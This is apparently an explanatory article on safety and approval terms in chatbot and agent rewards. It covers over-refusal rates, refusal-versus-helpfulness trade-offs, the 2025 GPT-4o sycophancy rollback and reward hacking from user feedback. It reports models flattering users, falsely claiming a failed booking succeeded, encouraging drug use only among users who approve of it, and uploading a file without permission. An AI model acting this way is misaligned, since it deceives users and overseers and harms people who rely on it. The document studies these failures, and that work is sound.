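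For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained chatbots with seven fixed weights on the cost. Weights of 5, 10 and 100 sacrificed helpfulness, while 0.01 and 0.5 sacrificed safety. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than the adjustable multiplier did. (They call the fixed-weight method reward shaping, although it isn't potential-based.)

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished chatbot meets its limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the chatbot is writing, without changing its training. Any such limit depends on the accuracy of the cost model, and Dai and colleagues' cost models misclassified about 15% of test replies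 in the last two rounds.

### Grading how the chatbot refuses

Mu and colleagues wanted to control how a chatbot refuses as well as whether it refuses. It should answer a request for criminal advice with a short apology and a statement that it can't help. If someone mentions suicide, it should reply more warmly and acknowledge the person's feelings, but give no methods. It should fully answer harmless requests, including borderline ones such as classifying a hateful text. Human annotators had trouble applying such policies. Some preferred replies that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to people elsewhere.

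The team broke the policies down into yes-or-no statements, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticises the user". A language model acting as grader estimated the probability φ that each statement was true of a reply. The reward was

total reward = helpfulness score + w1 × φ1 + w2 × φ2 + …

They set the weights with a short calculation instead of trial and error. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four replies of known quality, such as one perfect refusal, two clumsy ones and one with the forbidden content. They then chose weights that put the better reply in each pair at least 1 point ahead wherever possible. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

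| Reply to a request for criminal advice | Helpfulness score | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Instructions | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Mu and colleagues compared three large chatbots. One was trained only for helpfulness, one also learned from human safety ratings (after the correction), and one used the rule-based reward. Team members then judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

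| Training | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Human safety ratings | 0% | 15.3% |
| Rule-based reward | 2.7% | 3.0% |

They summarised each row with an F1 score, which combines the two success rates. The rule-based reward scored highest, at 97.1, against 91.7 for human ratings. But F1 treats the two kinds of error alike, and anyone who thinks an unsafe reply is ten times as bad as a needless refusal would choose the chatbot trained on human ratings. That chatbot was also safer on unsafe prompts from real conversations, giving unsafe replies 0.2% of the time, compared with 4% for the rule-based chatbot.

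In tests on a smaller chatbot, large hand-picked weights made it about as safe as human ratings did, with far fewer needless refusals, but the fitted weights produced fewer still. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 44%, and chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. A poor grader seems to reward refusing in general because it can't recognise when an answer would be better.

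### Scoring the reply instead of the request

The rule-based reward still depends on sorting requests into those to refuse and those to answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this sorting can be fragile. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, for details of an electrical circuit that would ignite a firework material from a distance. It gave full specifications when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

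OpenAI's replacement, which it introduced with GPT-5, scores what the reply contains. The chatbot first learns from examples to choose among a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 for a reply that follows the content policy, 0 for a serious violation, and something in between for a mild one. A reply earns helpfulness credit for doing what the user asked, but also for clearly explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. OpenAI also changed the policy to judge replies by whether they would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than by whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing.

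Here are some invented scores for the circuit request:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with safety advice and official sources | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| General advice with a few risky details | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the scores has two advantages over adding them: a seriously unsafe reply gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets very little, however safe it is. Jaeger and colleagues' driving reward similarly multiplies progress by penalty factors. But multiplying doesn't strictly enforce the policy. The last reply in the table violates it slightly and still scores highest. If that reply's safety score were 0.5, its reward would be 0.4 and the refusal with advice would score highest instead. The designer no longer chooses a weight, but has to decide how quickly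 the safety score falls as violations get worse.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The last column shows how often the reviewers found each model's reply more helpful than the other's; the rest were ties.

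| Model | Safe replies | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completions) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence for the training method. In a separate test with an automatic grader and about 9,000 prompts, safe-completion training made the model safer on requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. Safety stayed about the same on plainly harmless and plainly malicious requests, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

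Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than 1 point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with useful alternatives a higher one. The outside reviewers did not use such a scale and still preferred the new replies.

Safe-completion training also made the remaining unsafe replies less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

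According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a growing line of research trains chatbots to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* itself keeps the decision to refuse but makes the refusal more constructive.

### A finite penalty in crisis conversations

Declining to help is not always the safe choice. When someone in an emotional-support conversation mentions suicide, the chatbot has to act, for instance by urging the person to call a hotline. Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, trained a policy to choose among ten counselling steps in simulated conversations. One step was crisis intervention. Its safety rewards were

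| Situation | Step chosen | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Crisis intervention | +4 |
| High risk | Anything else | −1 |
| No risk | Crisis intervention | −2 |

The last line discourages the policy from treating every sad remark as an emergency, much like a penalty for needless refusals. The policy also earned rewards for choosing a step suited to the person's way of thinking and for reducing their distress.

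The trained policy chose crisis intervention in 80.7% of 938 high-risk cases and missed about 180. It missed them even though Zhong and colleagues had included the human risk-level label in its input, so it did not have to detect the danger itself. In 9.2% of the high-risk cases, the policy's estimate of future reward was no higher for crisis intervention than for the best alternative. The policy raised false alarms in 3.05% of normal cases.

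The safety reward still made a large difference. Zhong and colleagues used the policy's choices to train a language model, which then had to recognise high-risk cases without the label. It missed 31% of them, compared with 64% when they left the safety reward out.

Zhong and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the chance of a safe choice approaches 100% as the penalty grows without limit. The proof covers a policy that chooses each step with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the step's expected return and τ controls how random the choice is. If the policy is choosing between a safe and an unsafe step and τ = 1, it picks the safe step 88% of the time when that step's expected return is 2 points higher, and 98% of the time when it is 4 points higher. No finite difference raises the chance to 100%, so they don't claim to guarantee safety.

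### Measuring needless refusals

The best-known test of over-refusal is XSTest, a set of 250 hand-written safe prompts that contain alarming words. OR-Bench extends the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes both and notes that XSTest's creators traced many false refusals to particular words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) cites FalseReject, a newer resource for training models to reason about the context of a request.

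A chatbot can avoid a question without saying no, so scoring the replies takes some judgement. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) follows OR-Bench in using a language model to sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale that runs from a direct answer to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. In training, its reward for harmless prompts is the average of a helpfulness score and a score from a judge that discourages refusing.

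The measured rate of over-refusal can vary greatly with the test. The chatbot that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety ratings refused 15.6% of the harmless prompts in their internal test but only 4.5% of the XSTest prompts they used. A low rate also means little without a test of harmful requests, since a chatbot that answers everything never over-refuses. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures both refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones across many models.

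Newer tests cover particular professions. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models that an organisation could run on its own computers, and found that mentioning a legal authority made them refuse more often. A cybersecurity study found that refusals also increased when users said they had authorisation. This may be because people trying to get around a chatbot's safety training often claim a legitimate purpose, so the claim has become a warning sign.

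### Refusals in 2026

The leading laboratories now report low rates of over-refusal. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest rates of any recent model and still handled harmful requests well. In September, it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Their *System Card* (2026) reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

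OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly reports the safe completion rate, the share of cases where the model's reply and actions stay within policy. GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was more helpful on legitimate ones, with fewer needless refusals and judgemental caveats. OpenAI built these tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores don't measure how often errors occur in ordinary use.

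Users can still get many refusals that testing the model alone would miss. Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026 with classifiers, separate programs that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic showing no such handover in more than 95% of sessions.

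According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the outside testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It also refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's because most sessions don't involve biology or cybersecurity.

By September, Anthropic had reduced false alarms for Fable 5.1 but kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic measured the low over-refusal rate on Mythos 5.1, the configuration with looser safeguards, so the result leaves out most of what Fable's classifiers block. Like the safety layer in the navigation tasks, a classifier is separate from the reward, and a developer can adjust its threshold without retraining the model.

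### Effects on reasoning and other abilities

Safety training can also have a side effect on tasks that involve no danger at all, such as solving equations. Researchers call the loss a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it by comparing a model's reasoning performance J before and after safety training:

change = J(after) − J(before)

If the change is negative, its size is the tax.

Safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. *Safety Tax* (2025) took models that had already learned to reason and trained them further on examples of safe replies. Training on a set of direct refusals lowered accuracy on reasoning tests by 15.16 points in one model and 14.64 in another. Training on another set, SafeChain, reduced reasoning less but also restored less safety.

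*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that the wording of the examples causes much of the loss in reasoning. People or other models usually write the examples, so a model that imitates them moves away from its own way of reasoning. When the examples were rewritten to resemble the model's own output, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than with the original examples in one set, which were direct refusals, and 21.2% higher than with those in another, with no reduction in safety. The loss grew with the distance between the examples and the model's usual output.

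These experiments trained models by imitation, so they don't show what happens when a developer adds a safety term to a reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study of RLHF in general by Lin and colleagues, which found that it made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the best remedy they tested, but a slight loss remained.

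Mu and colleagues' three chatbots are a more direct test because all three had the same helpfulness training. MMLU tests broad knowledge, HellaSwag tests common sense, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Training | MMLU | HellaSwag | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 75.9% | 94.0% | 38.5% |
| Human safety ratings | 75.6% | 94.4% | 39.8% |
| Rule-based reward | 74.4% | 94.1% | 38.8% |

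The differences are small enough to be due to chance. One likely reason is that Mu and colleagues mixed a little safety material into ordinary training, whereas the models in *Safety Tax* went through a separate final safety stage with nothing to maintain their reasoning. Even the chatbot that refused 15% of harmless requests did as well as the others on these tests, so its over-refusal did not come from a loss of ability.

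## The ChatGPT update that rewarded user approval

Paid annotators and automatic graders supplied most of the judgements behind the chatbot rewards described so far. A company with millions of users can also collect judgements from those users. ChatGPT users can mark any reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which gives OpenAI free data on what they like. But people can like replies that don't serve them well, and many like being told that they are right.

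Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that AI assistants often wrongly admitted to mistakes when users questioned them, and copied users' errors. It traced part of the problem to human ratings, which sometimes favoured a well-written reply that confirmed a mistaken belief over one that corrected it.

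### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

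Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI did not publish the signal's weight.

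The tests before release mostly looked good. The model did well on fixed sets of questions, and the safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. No test required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

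Hill and Valentino-DeVries of *The New York Times*, who with colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model validated people too readily and did too much to keep them talking.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured approval, which the training had also rewarded. A model that had learned to flatter would likely do well on it.

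OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together tipped the model into sycophancy. It believes these changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory feature had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed only too much focus on short-term feedback.

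Hill and Valentino-DeVries state more firmly that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Testing a version trained without the thumbs signal but with all the other changes would help show how much the signal contributed, but neither of OpenAI's posts reports such a test.

### How a small term can reverse a ranking

Suppose a user shows the chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. A frank reply points out the flaw, and a flattering one praises the plan. The main reward scores the frank reply slightly higher, but users approve of the flattering one much more. With invented scores, and an approval signal of weight w, the totals are

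| Reply | Main reward | Approval | Total at w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 7.0 | 5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Flattering | 6.5 | 9 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 |

The flattering reply scores higher overall once w exceeds 0.125. The main reward still puts the frank reply half a point ahead, but the new signal now outweighs that lead. In this way, a new signal can weaken an old one even when nobody lowers the old one's weight.

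Testing each change separately can miss the problem. With the same numbers and w = 0.1, the frank reply still leads by 0.1. Suppose another change in the same update adds 0.3 to the flattering reply's score. With that change but no approval signal, the frank reply leads 7.0 to 6.8. With both, the flattering reply wins 7.7 to 7.5.

Because of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, a chatbot doesn't always give the highest-scoring reply. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of such training:

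new probability ∝ original probability × exp(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. If the original model gave the two replies equally often and β is 5, the trained model flatters 8% of the time at w = 0, 38% at w = 0.1 and 82% at w = 0.2. Doubling β raises the last figure to 95% and lowers the first to under 1%. Stronger training therefore makes flattery more common or rarer depending on which reply scores higher.

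Shapira and colleagues proved that, when there are many possible replies, sycophancy rises if the average of exp(β × reward) is higher for replies that agree with the user's false belief than for replies that correct it. When training is weak (small β), comparing the average rewards is enough. When it is strong (large β), a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can outweigh the rest.

Raters can prefer agreement most of the time without producing this tilt. Suppose they prefer an agreeing reply 60% of the time when it is compared with nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time when it is compared with the tenth, which is outstanding. The reward model fits the log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing reply, which average slightly below zero here, so corrections get the higher average reward.

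Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions as the number of replies grew, and fell on the others. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* similarly found that stronger optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

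Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty λ from any reply that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(M_agree / M_correct))

where each M is the average of exp(β × reward) over that group of replies. In the business-plan example at w = 0.2, λ is 0.3, which cancels the flattering reply's lead and returns flattery to the original 50%. The penalty can't make the chatbot franker than it was before training. It also needs a program that detects agreement, and a chatbot trained against that program may learn to exploit its errors. They did not test the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

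### Experiments with user feedback

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran the kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's account. They work at Meta, whose chatbot lets users put a heart on a reply. Users do this for about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it to train three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this reward had. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Real users then sent each version at least a million prompts.

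| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell even though its weight stayed the same. OpenAI believes its own primary signal lost influence in a similar way. Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. The helpfulness figures come from a reward model, so a 16% drop doesn't mean the replies were 16% less useful. The smaller gain in hearts is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

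The chatbot learned to say goodbye because users often give a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. With the largest weight, the chatbot sometimes responded to gibberish with one farewell after another. OpenAI's testers had complained of the opposite, a model that kept prolonging the conversation, so the side effects seem to depend on what people are doing when they give their approval.

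Hearts had looked like a good surrogate because, among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But that relationship came from chatbots that had not been trained to earn hearts. Anyone judging an A/B test by hearts alone would have picked the version with the most needless goodbyes.

Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights, much as designers of self-driving rewards did. They suggest it would be better to reward hearts only when a reply is already helpful enough, but they did not test this. Their chatbots became more cheerful, but the experiment did not measure whether the chatbots agreed with false statements, so it is better evidence of reward hacking than of sycophancy.

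In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for more serious harm, using language models to play the users. They started with a small chatbot that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down when told about it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded.

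In another setting, some users who asked for advice about a problem such as drug use approved of replies that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users approved of such replies, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Such behaviour would barely change an average over all users, and the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training.

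Two remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce its harmful advice, even when that data made up 75% of the training material. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking claims, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. These results show that the incentive can produce such behavior, but not how often real users would reward it, because Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' weaknesses into the experiment.

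### What OpenAI changed

In its May 2025 post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) adds that the company had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, but gives no details.

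For GPT-5, released the same month, OpenAI added another surrogate term. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real traffic, the main model's sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. A model trained to lower a sycophancy score should do well on a similar score, so outside tests are useful. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* described a *Wall Street Journal* report on two such studies. One found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the other found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusions.

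When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it restored a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Many of these conversations went on for weeks or months, so the April update, which lasted less than a week, can't account for all of them. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

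OpenAI still has reasons to want users' approval. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and an internal memo in October 2025 included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI argues that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, but the A/B test in April suggested that they may also return because it flatters them.

### Rewards for personality that spread

A reward for one style of reply can also change replies that it never scored. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and it rose further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many per reply as in other replies.

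OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets its researchers checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to replies to the same problems that didn't. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. Yet as mentions of the creatures became more common in those replies, they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the instructions.

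OpenAI suspects a feedback loop. The reward made goblins more common in the model's output, and developers then used some of that output as examples for further training. GPT-5.5's training examples contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them.

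There is good evidence that the reward started the habit, though OpenAI did not report training a model without the reward for comparison. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to trace, much easier than a slight increase in flattery would be, because anyone can search for the word.

More seriously, training for warmth can make a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 points when the user stated a belief. The models learned warmth through fine-tuning, so this isn't direct evidence about reward terms, but it suggests that making a model friendlier can also make it more likely to agree with users.

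Good behavior can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being in realistic conversations. These conversations were a small share of its training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The model still improved on 44 of 53 tests, which covered areas such as sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests unrelated to health.

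## Safety rewards for language-model agents that use tools

The chatbot rewards described so far score what a model writes. Many language models now also use tools, which are programs for sending email, running code, searching files or spending money, so developers have to reward what the model does as well. Harm often comes from a sequence of actions. Reading a customer's file and emailing a supplier are harmless on their own, but an agent that does one after the other may leak the customer's details.

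Agents also have more ways to be careful than chatbots do. An agent asked to clear out a folder of old invoices could refuse, which is safe but useless. It could also check which invoices are still unpaid, move the files instead of deleting them, or ask the owner before deleting anything. Its final message might be the same whether or not it took these precautions, so rewarding only the message can't train it to take them.

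### Scores for whole runs

One remedy is to score everything the agent did. *RUBAS* (2026) scores each run on four things: the safety of the tool use, of the details passed to each tool, and of the final reply, plus helpfulness. An agent that attached the customer's file to its email would lose points for the details it passed, even if sending an email was reasonable. Training on these scores made several models safer on a range of tests while preserving their usefulness.

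*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also rewards complete runs for using tools safely, refusing when appropriate and resisting malicious text in a tool's output. It trains the model only on the words the model wrote, so that the model learns when to check, act or refuse and doesn't learn to imitate tool output.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses a training method now common for tool-using agents, in which the model attempts each task several times. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. Li and Shi point out that the model learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. If the only reward is for success, this happens whenever all the attempts fail or all of them succeed, even if some of the successful ones broke rules.

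Suppose an agent makes four attempts to repair a server, and all of them fail. One attempt also deletes a database, so the designer subtracts 1 point.

| Attempt | Advantage, success reward only | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for the fault | 0 | +0.25 |
| Restarts the server | 0 | +0.25 |
| Deletes a database | 0 | −0.75 |
| Does nothing | 0 | +0.25 |

Before the agent has learned to repair anything, the penalty teaches it not to delete databases. But training encourages doing nothing exactly as much as it encourages looking for the fault. If the agent keeps failing, it learns only from the penalty and may stop acting, like the parked delivery robot. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. When they trained agents on penalties with no reward for success, the success rate fell to zero in every run.

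### Penalties for particular steps

Li works at Pine AI, a company whose agents make phone calls for customers. Li and Shi wanted agents to follow rules such as not calling outside business hours. Breaking such a rule doesn't stop an agent from settling a billing dispute, and may even help, so a reward for settling the dispute can't teach the agent to follow the rule.

In Li and Shi's method, a fixed program checks every action against a list of rules. It subtracts λ from the reward when an action breaks a rule and adds β when the agent takes a step that a rule requires, such as verifying a caller's identity. The agent still earns its reward for success. Li and Shi also show the agent a few scripted examples of good behaviour and phase out the rule rewards once it complies.

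They explain the value of the extra signal with a formula for how much the scores vary within a group of attempts. If O is the reward for success and Φ is the score for following the rules, with weight β, then

Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When all attempts fail or all succeed, the first and last terms are zero, and the agent learns only from differences in Φ. The last term matters when breaking a rule helps the agent succeed. For example, suppose two attempts succeed by breaking a rule and the other two obey it and fail. If success earns 1 point and breaking the rule loses 1, all four attempts score zero and the agent learns nothing. Li and Shi partly avoid this by applying the penalty only to the offending action, so training can discourage that action and still reinforce the rest of a successful run.

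The first tests of the method used simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained with only the success reward learned the tasks but broke rules in nearly every run. Agents trained with the full method kept a high success rate and almost never broke a rule.

TerminalBench is a more realistic test, in which the agent types commands into a real computer system and can damage its files. Li and Shi trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, five times with each reward.

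| Measure | Success reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful actions per run | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per run | About 4 | About 13 |

The agent with penalties took about three times as many productive actions, so it did not become passive. Its harmful actions fell from almost one per productive action to one per twenty. The effect on task completion is much less certain. The difference of 2.5 percentage points is well within the variation between repetitions, but so few attempts succeeded that the test could easily have missed a real loss. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test the method on a model that can do the tasks.

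In another experiment, a model tried to fix software bugs that were far too hard for it. With only the success reward, it took about 1.5 productive actions per run throughout training. With additional rewards for running tests and editing code, it took 6.5 in one repetition and 11.4 in another, but it still fixed practically none of the bugs. Li and Shi note that part of the increase follows directly from rewarding these actions. Running tests is a behavioural hint, like the bleach in the cleaning-robot example, and an agent can do more of it without producing working software.

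The method also had a mild side effect. In a set of file-handling tasks, agents that kept receiving the rule rewards after learning the rules gradually began to take too many precautions and run for too long. Phasing out those rewards prevented this.

### Rewards for asking first

An agent that isn't sure whether its user would approve of an action can ask. Suppose a completed purchase is worth 10 points to the user, an unwanted purchase loses 50, and each interruption costs 1. If p is the chance that the user would object, the agent's options are worth

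buy = 10(1 − p) − 50p

ask = 10(1 − p) − 1

and refusing is worth zero.

| Chance that the user objects | Buy | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.4 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 95% | −47 | −0.5 | 0 |

The agent should buy when p is below 2%, ask when it is between 2% and 90%, and refuse above that. Without the option of asking, it would have to refuse whenever p exceeded 17%, so asking lets it complete many purchases it would otherwise abandon. But if the designer leaves out the penalty for interrupting the user, asking is better than buying whenever p is above zero. The agent then asks about every purchase, even a pencil, which is the equivalent of over-refusal in a chatbot.

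*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with this by using different rewards for different kinds of request. For a harmless request, the agent has to make a correctly formatted tool call without asking for confirmation. For a malicious request, it must not call a tool at all. For a sensitive operation, it has to ask the user and follow the answer. The designer has to sort the training requests into these categories correctly, but doesn't need to set a penalty for interrupting the user.

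These rewards check the model's output for particular markers, such as the one that opens a tool call. The paper found that a model trained with only one of the checks could still try to call tools without writing the marker. The check would miss this, much as the delivery robot's range finder missed the people who scattered at the sound of the horn.

A task requirement can also lead an agent to take a harmful step that nobody thought to check. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, describes an unreleased model that solved a problem correctly by running code. The request also required a web source, so the model uploaded its own file to the internet without permission and could then cite it.

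Reward alone can't teach an agent to ask for access if it never asks during training. Li and Shi showed this with a task in which the agent had to read one file and request access before writing to another, protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but saved nothing. None of the agents trained only by reward learned to do this, because they never tried the required steps and so were never rewarded for them. After a single demonstration, the agent succeeded every time, including on new examples.

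In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that by April 2026 released models asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where OpenAI wanted them to, and in almost 100% of those involving financial transactions or high-stakes messages. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, so these figures are hard to interpret without a count of how often the models asked unnecessarily.

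### Where current models stand

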